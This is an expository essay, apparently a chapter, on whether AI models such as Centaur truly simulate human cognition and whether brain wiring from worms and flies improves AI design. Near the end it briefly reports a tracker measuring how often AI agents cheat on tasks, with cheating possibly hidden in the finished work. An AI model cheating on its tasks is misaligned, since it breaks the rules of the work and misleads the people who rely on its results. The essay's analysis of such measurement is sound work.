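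Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tried three versions:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant saw and did.
- They deleted everything except the keys that the participant pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

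Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of them when only the key presses were left. It did significantly better with the original text than with any altered version, so it makes some use of the context. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

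Ordering Centaur to answer J is a weaker test than it seems. Binz's team trained the model to predict what a participant did, and the record still showed that the participant had also pressed other keys, so a good prediction of the next key would ignore the order. Deleting the instructions isn't decisive either, because the record often reveals the task. In one example, it lists a tree's leafiness, the key pressed and the points the other key would have earned.

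The version with only the key presses is better evidence, since nothing in it describes a task. People do tend to repeat or alternate their choices, and a good model of behaviour should include these habits, but it can learn them without learning anything about how people judge trees or slot machines. The habits would also help it predict choices when the cover story changes from spaceships to magic carpets, so success there doesn't rule out this explanation.

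Live Science asked Binz's team about Liu and Ding's findings for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but the team did not respond. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, said that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but are enough "to shift the burden of proof".

### Letting the model play alone

In all these tests, Centaur sees a person's real choices up to each point and predicts only the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this can be misleading. Suppose the left slot machine pays out more often for 50 rounds, and then the right one does for the next 50. A player notices after five more rounds and switches, choosing left 55 times and then right 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is correct 98 times out of 99, but it never switches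 when it plays the game itself.

Binz's team had tested Centaur this way on three tasks, feeding its own choices back to it. On a task with two slot machines, it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 on average, against 52.8) and explored the less familiar machine about as much. In the treasure hunt, some people plan ahead using what they know about where each spaceship usually goes, while others repeat whichever choice last earned a reward. Centaur's simulated players included both types and mixtures of the two, as the human players did.

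Namazova and colleagues got worse results. In the game with the switch, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that no longer paid. The original Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted more like the team's comparison learner. That learner was a simulation, so this shows less about people than a human comparison would. Two other tests used human data. In one, people with six choices left experiment more than people with one left, and Centaur did not reproduce the difference. In the other, a card-sorting test not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people do.

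The two teams disagree about exploration on the same slot-machine task. Binz's team estimated how much each player valued new information, while Namazova's team measured how often players chose the better machine as the number of remaining choices changed. A model can earn about as much as people do while choosing differently. Centaur matches people's average choices well when it has a person's real choices to follow, but only on some tasks when it plays alone.

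### Simulating a particular person

Psych-101 has little information about who the participants were, so Centaur's information about a person comes mainly from their earlier key presses in the same session. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered survey questions, took a personality test and played economic games for real money, then repeated the surveys, test and games two weeks later.

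In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 one person's interview and survey answers and asked it to answer as that person. They withheld the answers they wanted to predict, and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the material they had given the model.

| Method | Matching answers on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
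| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

People agree with their own earlier answers only 79.5 per cent of the time, so no simulation could be expected to do much better than that. The best simulation from a prompt matches 72.8 per cent of answers, which is 92 per cent of people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the 85 per cent accuracy in an earlier version of the study is also a ratio of this kind, not the share of matching answers. These ratios make the simulations look better than they are, because always choosing the most common answer would score 75 per cent on the same scale without any knowledge of the individual. The best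 simulation from a prompt closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

The simulations captured individuals to some extent. Their answers matched the real person's 73 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for a simulation with no personal information. Part of this was retrieval. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

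The economic games were a harder test, because people's descriptions of their values may not show what they will do when money is at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for simulations that used interviews and surveys, 0.27 for those that used only demographic facts, and 0.28 for predicting the group average for everyone. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players kept closer than real people do to the choices that maximise earnings, and two hours of interview did not correct this.

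The simulations also distorted group results. Their answers varied only 87 per cent as much as the real ones. Across five psychology experiments, they typically exaggerated the treatment effect by a factor of 4.9, although they were good at ranking the effects by size.

Park's study comes closest to predicting the same person's choices in new situations, but it succeeds only partly for opinions and fails for the games. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested, for brain emulation, that a model could be good enough if its errors were no larger than a person's own inconsistency. This is a useful threshold, and the simulations have not reached it. The opinion questions were new only in that the model had not seen the answers, and a two-week retest does not show how someone would judge an unfamiliar dilemma or change their mind over ten years. Researchers could test all of this without measuring neurons,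 by following people for longer and recording more consequential decisions.

### Does a matching choice mean a matching process?

Binz and colleagues offered brain scans as evidence that Centaur also resembles people internally. They used fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a task with the same structure as the treasure hunt. For each person and brain region, they tried to predict the recorded activity from Centaur's internal activity as it processed the same choices. Centaur's predictions correlated better with the recordings than Llama's did, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data. In a second set of scans, of people reading sentences, Centaur's correlations were on average only 0.007 higher than Llama's.

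A model's similarity to brain scans is weak evidence that it shares a process with the brain. Two systems that track the same events, such as which option someone chose and whether it was rewarded, will have related activity even if they work differently. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models given only information about a task's structure, with no training on the task, can also produce high similarity to the scans. Such models also came close to Centaur's accuracy in predicting choices, though the scores are not strictly comparable because the team estimated these models' choice probabilities by sampling.

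Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur with what psychologists know about how people do the task. People hold about three or four items in mind and forget them, while Centaur can look back over the whole transcript. People update their expectations after each reward, but Centaur's adjustable values stay fixed while it plays. University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. Binz's team had found that Centaur's uncertainty predicted human response times well. These findings are compatible, since a model may be less certain on the questions where people are slower and still differ from them in other ways.

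Other critics think prediction is the wrong goal. In a paper also called *Centaur*, Bowers's group argues that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) adds that Centaur performs only one task, completing a story about someone in an experiment, so its success across 160 experiments is not evidence of a general theory of the mind. Binz acknowledged in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet point to such a theory, "at least not out of the box", but hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new ones.

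His team's example shows how that might work. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. If the best expert recommends only A, the next two only B, and the last both, B wins by three recommendations to two, but A has the best expert's support. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count recommendations and use the best expert only to break ties. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, and found that people sometimes follow the best expert against the majority. A readable rule that weighs both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did (71.7 for the rule and 72.5 for Centaur, where lower is better).

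*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a method that uses a language model to write cognitive models as short programs. These programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best models that psychologists had written by hand. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026) is accompanied by Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that gives researchers more data.

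Behaviour alone can therefore rule out many processes and suggest better ones, but it can't distinguish between processes that produce the same choices, errors and response times. For example, the drift-diffusion model can arise from several differently wired circuits. Choosing between them requires neural evidence, preferably from experiments that disturb the circuit. The digital sphinx shows the risk of skipping that step, because it walks realistically but its biology is wrong. None of the models here has been shown to judge by the same process as a person, and there is good evidence that Centaur does not.

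### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that this whole approach is bound to fail in practice. They accept that human thought can be understood as a form of computation, so they do not deny that a human-like program is possible. Their claim is that nobody can find one by learning from data in a feasible amount of time, and that any AI system built in the short run is at best a decoy.

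Their formal version of the problem gives the engineer every advantage. The engineer can draw examples of human behaviour in all sorts of situations and use any learning method to look for a program no longer than a fixed limit, K. For each situation *s*, some set of behaviours B_s counts as human-like, out of all possible behaviours B. The program has to satisfy

probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

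The fraction is the success rate of picking behaviours at random, and ε(n) is a small margin above it, where n is the size of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than a formula such as 1/n². Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 20 of them human-like, and n is 100. Random picking succeeds 2 per cent of the time, so with a margin of 1/n² the program would need to succeed only 2.01 per cent of the time. The engineer's method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

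The theorem is that even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows as a fixed power of n. If the time doubled with each unit of n, a problem of size 100 would take about 10³⁰ steps. The proof assumes that no fast method, even one that uses randomness, can solve every problem in a large family whose solutions are easy to check. It then shows that a fast learner could tell whether some short program explains a set of data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, a problem known to be as hard as any in that family.

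Other researchers have objected to applying this mathematics to people. The proof covers learning from any distribution of situations and behaviours, including ones whose pattern is almost perfectly hidden. Human behaviour is only one such distribution and may be much easier to learn. Finding the shortest route between many cities is also intractable in general, yet delivery companies routinely find good routes. Learning methods also pick up some kinds of pattern more easily than others, and the patterns in human behaviour may be among the easier ones. To apply the theorem to people, someone would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

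Centaur and Park's simulations both beat random guessing by far more than the theorem's margin. These results are compatible with the theorem, which concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become larger, because multiple-choice questions and slot machines are small situations. A defender could reasonably say that the hard cases are open-ended judgements, such as those of a juror or a doctor. But the results do show that a learner can find usable patterns in at least some human choices, so the theorem can't settle the question without evidence about human behaviour.

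If human judgement turned out to be one of the hard cases, a model that learns only from behaviour could not match even people's average choices. The theorem does not cover models that also learn from brain measurements, so neural data might then help to match choices as well as explain them.

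## Does AI design need detailed knowledge of the brain?

Centaur learned from records of human choices and used no data about the brain. Other researchers have built AI systems around the real wiring of a worm or a fly. If detailed wiring maps help AI designers, these systems should outperform similar ones with arbitrary wiring. Some do, but the result often depends on how the researchers scramble the wiring for comparison and which parts of the systems they train.

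### Controllers built on the worm's touch circuit

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, used the circuit that sends a worm forwards or backwards when someone taps its dish, a close relative of the one Chalfie traced. They kept its 11 neurons, its 28 connections and each connection's type (excitatory, inhibitory or electrical), and engineered almost everything else. In one task the circuit had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The sensory neurons received the pole's angle and the cart's position instead of a touch, and the output of the neurons for crawling moved the cart. A program set the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the cells by repeatedly changing them at random and keeping the changes that improved the score.

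The team compared the circuit with ten randomly wired ones of the same size, which they trained in the same way.

| Task (higher scores are better) | Touch circuit | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 866 | 138 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 91.5 | 54 |
| Making a simulated animal run | 2,891 | 1,743 |

These averages include failed attempts. In a separate comparison, the circuit scored 1,169 on the pole task, close to the 1,187 and 1,191 scored by ordinary networks trained with standard methods. The team also trained the circuit in a simulator to park, and it then parked a real rover.

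The random circuits were a weak control. Their only constraint was that no connection could lead into a sensory neuron, so some may have lacked good routes from sensors to motors. The touch circuit has such routes because it evolved to turn touch into movement. Its advantage may come from that general layout rather than its particular connections.

*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020) describes a controller that keeps a car in its lane with 19 neurons and 253 synapses. It borrows only the layout of the worm's nervous system. The neurons form four groups named after the worm's (sensory, inter, command and motor), but a program picked the individual connections at random within a few rules. A conventional image-processing network reduced each camera image to 32 features for the 19 neurons. With so few neurons,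 an engineer can examine what each one contributes to the steering, which is an advantage in a car, but any network that small would have much the same advantage, whether or not it resembled a worm's.

### From liquid neurons to language models

The same researchers also changed how each artificial neuron responds over time. In a "liquid" network, the time constant that sets how slowly a neuron's signal fades depends on the input, whereas it is fixed in the leaky integrator that Tanimoto's team fitted to the worm's AWB neuron.

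The idea comes from how chemical synapses work. A transmitter opens channels in the receiving cell, and the current through them depends on the cell's own voltage, V:

C dV/dt = G_leak (E_leak − V) + G_syn (E_syn − V)

C is the cell's capacity to store charge, each G measures how easily current flows, and each E is the voltage that current pulls the cell towards. Collecting the terms in V gives a time constant of C / (G_leak + G_syn). If C and G_leak are both 1, the time constant is 1 when the synapse is silent and 0.2 when a strong input raises G_syn to 4. The input therefore both changes the voltage and makes the cell respond five times faster. Chemical synapses behave this way in many animals, so the engineers needed general knowledge of neurons here, not the worm's map.

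*Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (2018) proves that a large enough liquid network can imitate other changing systems as closely as desired. Ordinary continuous-time networks can do the same, so the proof shows that the liquid design keeps this ability but doesn't show that it is better.

Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao (2026) survey the later history in *Continuous-Time Machine Learning*. Simulating a liquid network is slow because its equations must be solved step by step, so its inventors replaced this process with a formula that approximates the solution and gives similar accuracy with much less computation. The newest models in this line are the LFM2 language models, which have between 350 million and 8.3 billion adjustable values and are made by Liquid AI, a company founded by Hasani, Lechner and two colleagues. LFM2 consists mainly of short convolutions,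 which combine neighbouring pieces of text, and attention, which lets a model draw on any earlier piece. Both are common parts of language models, and neither contains a worm's connections. This line of work kept less of the worm as it moved closer to commercial AI. Some researchers still use worm circuits in robots, including robots that handle objects (*A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core*, 2026).

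### The worm's wiring as a fixed network

The digital sphinx kept the worm's network fixed and trained only the decoder that read its activity. Tuthill's team compared this with reservoir computing, in which engineers feed a signal into a fixed network, the reservoir, and train only a simple readout. Because the network stays fixed, researchers can use the technique to compare wiring patterns.

In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) tested a network based on the connections among 297 worm neurons. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. They took predicted signs for 1,740 connections from a database and gave the other 1,864 random signs in the same proportion, about 24 per cent inhibitory. They fed the network streams of random numbers and measured how well a readout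 could recover earlier inputs and compute simple functions of them, and how differently the network responded to different inputs. They repeated this 200 times, each time with 96 combinations of settings, such as how strongly the input drives the network.

Shuffling the strengths, the connections or both raised the average score on all three measures. But the real wiring's scores varied less across combinations of settings, and older inputs disturbed its response to recent ones less. When the team gave every connection the same strength but kept its sign, shuffling lowered the scores.

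The researchers point out a complication in this comparison. Before testing, they rescaled the networks so that all had equally strong feedback overall, as is standard in reservoir computing. Suppose the target is 0.9, the real network starts at 18 and a shuffled one at 9 (invented numbers). The researchers would multiply the real connections by 0.05 and the shuffled ones by 0.1, leaving the shuffled network's connections twice as strong. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of this extra strength. Shuffling also joined the neurons of the worm's feeding organ, which are isolated in the real wiring, to the rest of the network.

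Other studies found a similar trade-off. A conference poster, *Random and biological network connectivity for reservoir computing*, reports that random networks remember better than biologically wired ones. *Non-random brain connectome wiring* reports that networks built from pieces of the fly's wiring withstand lost neurons and changed settings better than random ones, and attributes this to neurons that connect to themselves. Such connections can't explain the worm network's steadiness in Churchland's study, because the team had removed them all.

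The connection strengths in the worm's map are not the best ones for engineering. In *The Whale That Outswam Evolution* (2026), a search program adjusted the strengths in the worm network and raised its memory score, roughly the number of past inputs that a readout can recover, from 1.39 to 23.91. The biological strengths were a better starting point than random ones, but the search produced most of the gain.

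The evidence from larger brains is no clearer. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, used human brain scans, which map bundles of fibres between regions and not individual neurons. In adults, the wiring's apparent advantage over rewired networks came mostly from which connections were strong, and only a little from which regions were connected. Newborns' wiring had a large advantage, but an artificial "small-world" network, in which most links are local and a few are long, did as well or better.

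*Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) reports that random wiring can be more accurate than the fly's real wiring on visual tasks if it can use long connections freely. Random networks with the same total length of wiring and a similar mix of long and short connections always did slightly worse than the fly's. A fly has to grow its wiring and supply it with energy, so it benefits from using less of it. A designer whose network runs on ordinary computer chips has much less reason to limit the length of connections.

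Scrambling can also add useful connections to a network by accident. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated foragers for 600 generations, some with a compressed version of the fly's wiring and some with scrambled versions. The scrambling sent more than 10 per cent of the smell system's output straight to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012 per cent in the fly. Park found no difference in fitness averaged over the run, and by the end the agents with the fly's compressed wiring were slightly less fit.

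The result that most favours the worm's wiring is also the least believable. *Elegans-AI* (2024) reports that networks with this wiring beat rewired ones and correctly labelled 99.99 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-100, a standard collection sorted into 100 categories. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that nearly 6 per cent of the labels in its test set are wrong. A model that matched 99.99 per cent of the labels would have to reproduce almost every error, which suggests a flaw in how the networks were tested.

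### Teaching a fly's wiring to add

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, used the map of a male fly's central nervous system, with its 25.6 million connections, to decide which artificial neurons could influence which. They ignored the number of synapses and whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory, and gave each connection a random strength that training then adjusted. They fixed the input and the readout, so all the learning happened in the network.

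One network learned to add two whole numbers with a total of no more than 100. There are 5,151 such sums. The team trained it on 3,584, used 775 to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 792. They kept pairs such as 38 + 45 and 45 + 38 in the same set, so the network could not have seen a test sum in reverse.

A second network learned a language of 100 words about sensations on a fly's legs. For example, its sensory neurons received strong pressure on the right middle leg and then weak movement on the right front leg. The network was then asked "What did I feel?" and had to describe the two events in order. The main test used two scenes, with the same two events in opposite orders, and a description of each. The network passed only if it rated both correct pairings of scene and description above both incorrect ones, which had a one-in-six chance of happening by guessing.

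For comparison, the team trained rewired networks in which each neuron kept the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but almost all of the connections were with different neurons.

| Test | Fly's wiring | Rewired, average | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, unseen sums | 92.8% | 67.9% | 0.5% (always giving the same answer) |
| Language, four placements of inputs and outputs | 61.6% | 44.2% | 16.7% (guessing) |
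| Language, main placement, 20 rewired networks | 71.4% | 46.6% | 16.7% (guessing) |
| Language, with another scene's sensations | 19.3% | 13.0% | 16.7% (guessing) |

The best of the 20 rewired networks scored 58.9 per cent, well below the fly's wiring. The last row shows that the network used the sensations and was not just choosing the likelier sentence. It used them unevenly, though. In a test that changed one feature of a scene at a time, it detected a change in duration 59 per cent of the time and a change in speed only 4 per cent of the time.

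This is good evidence that the fly's arrangement helped with this method of training, but the cause is not yet known. About 30 per cent of the fly's connections run in both directions between the same two neurons, compared with 0.5 per cent after rewiring. Rewiring also shortened the average route from the sensory neurons to the outputs from 2.6 steps to 1.4. If two-way connections explain the advantage, a designer could add them to any network without copying the fly's wiring.

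The study also shows little about whether the fly's wiring is better than an ordinary AI design. The addition network had about 7,000 adjustable connections for every sum it trained on. In the language task, the team compared the fly's wiring with a conventional network that had about the same number of adjustable values and connected every neuron to every other. The conventional network was trained with settings developed for the fly's wiring and scored 8.7 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so it had probably learned almost nothing. Liu points out that machine-learning researchers know this problem as the under-tuned baseline. Liu also cites a study by Dhiman of the fly's visual system, in which the wiring's early advantage over a random network vanished once all the networks started from the same random strengths and each neuron in the random one kept its number of connections. However,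 Dhiman tested only the first five and ten steps of training.

The fly's real wiring can outperform a scrambled version without adding much to an AI system. *What Survives on Real Drawings* (2026) used the wiring of the fly's optic lobe as the first stage of a system that reads architectural drawings. Rewiring that stage sharply lowered its scores, but the fly component added little once the system had a trained decoder.

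### What should AI borrow from brains?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made the best-known case for innate structure in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). Many animals can walk, hide or hunt soon after birth, before they could have learned much, so evolution must have built much of their ability into their wiring.

The genome, however, is too small to list a large brain's connections. Picking one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is some 600,000 times too few. The worm's 7,000 synapses need about nine bits each, or 63,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million. The worm's genome could therefore in principle list every connection, while the human genome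 can only contain rules for growing them. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and thinks rules compact enough to fit in a genome could help AI systems learn from fewer examples.

If Zador is right, AI designers would benefit from copying the wiring rules rather than the finished map. Barabási and Beynon (2021) tried this by adjusting the rules that determine which artificial neurons connect, instead of adjusting each connection directly. In 2023 Zador and a large group of neuroscientists and AI researchers proposed a broader programme called NeuroAI. They suggested an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal would have to move around and interact with the world as skilfully as the real one.

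Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had argued nearly the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build human knowledge into their systems, but general methods that could use more computing power eventually beat those systems by a wide margin. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complicated for designers to build in, and that they should build in only methods that can discover such things.

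Computer vision partly supports both sides. Barabási and Beynon note that innate brain structure inspired convolutional networks, which dominated the field for years. Engineers took from the visual cortex the idea that each neuron looks at a small patch of the scene and that the same detector repeats across it. They needed no connectome for this, because biologists had worked out the main facts with electrodes by the 1960s. The networks learned the rest through training. Borrowing from brains has therefore helped AI at least once, but at a level far coarser than a wiring diagram.

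Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, thinks that neither a better map of the brain nor more computing power would address the problem. Kirkpatrick argues that computability theory, the mathematical account of what computers can do, was deliberately narrower than human thought from the start. Engineers then built machines to fit the theory, and biologists used the machines as models of the brain. The paper concludes that devices could replicate people only with a new kind of computing, mainly because mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside computers' logic and neurons do more than transistors.

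Goodstein's theorem, a statement about sequences of whole numbers, shows what the first point might involve. Mathematicians have proved it using stronger axioms about infinite sets, and have shown that the usual axioms of arithmetic alone are not enough. This is a limit of the arithmetic axioms, and a computer that starts from the stronger ones can check the proof too. To support Kirkpatrick's conclusion, someone would have to show that people can reach theorems that no computer could reach from any axioms people accept.

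Biological neurons are more complex than artificial ones, but copying them doesn't require a new kind of computing. Beniaguev, Segev and London's artificial network matched a simulated cortical neuron on ordinary computers, which suggests that copying a brain would need more computation of the same kind.

### What AI has done without a solved brain

AI systems can now do work that people regard as the height of human thought. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI reported that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. This 1991 problem is about how sharply waves can focus. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the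 Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

Nobody had a complete simulation of the worm when these proofs appeared, let alone an account of how a mathematician's brain works. People can therefore build machines that reason at this level without first fully understanding the brain. At least for mathematics, this contradicts the Cogburns' view that body and emotion are essential to intelligence.

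The proofs also pose a problem for Kirkpatrick's argument, because ordinary digital computers produced them. Within a day of its discovery, the local smoothing proof had been written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. A defender could reply that Kirkpatrick wrote about replicating people, which is a different aim from proving theorems.

AI whose design draws little on detailed brain maps may still help neuroscientists understand those maps. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, for example, used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write part of the code for its simulated fly.

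### What good performance does not show

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a proof is correct however anyone found it, and Lean can check its steps. No such checker exists for a verdict, a diagnosis in an unusual patient or a decision about whom to trust. In those cases, people rely partly on knowing how a human expert tends to reason, what they care about and where they are likely to go wrong.

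High ability does not guarantee any of these. Centaur predicted choices well, but there is good evidence that its process differs from a person's. High ability also doesn't ensure that a system follows the rules of its task. The security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat, in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, the agents' cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who saw only the finished work might not be able to tell which runs involved cheating.

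Mistakes are the easiest of the three to compare. Suppose a doctor and a program each read the same 100 scans and each get 95 right. If their mistakes were unrelated, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5 per cent of the scans. Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure of error consistency in 2020 that counts only agreement beyond this level:

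consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the doctor and the program share four of their five mistakes, they agree on 98 scans and score 0.79. If they share none, they agree on 90 and score −0.05. Their accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second the program fails on scans the doctor finds easy, so a colleague who double-checked only the difficult scans would miss its errors.

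Geirhos's team found that image-recognition networks shared people's mistakes only slightly more often than chance would predict, whereas people shared one another's far more often. One of the networks, CORnet-S, was modelled on the primate visual system, but its mistakes were no more human-like than those of an ordinary network. In a 2021 follow-up, the team found signs that training networks on ten to a thousand times as many images made their mistakes more human-like. For these tasks, adding data did more than using a brain-like design to make a network's mistakes resemble people's. The studies are several years old and cover only pictures, but a hospital or a court could run the same comparison on its own decisions without recording neural activity.
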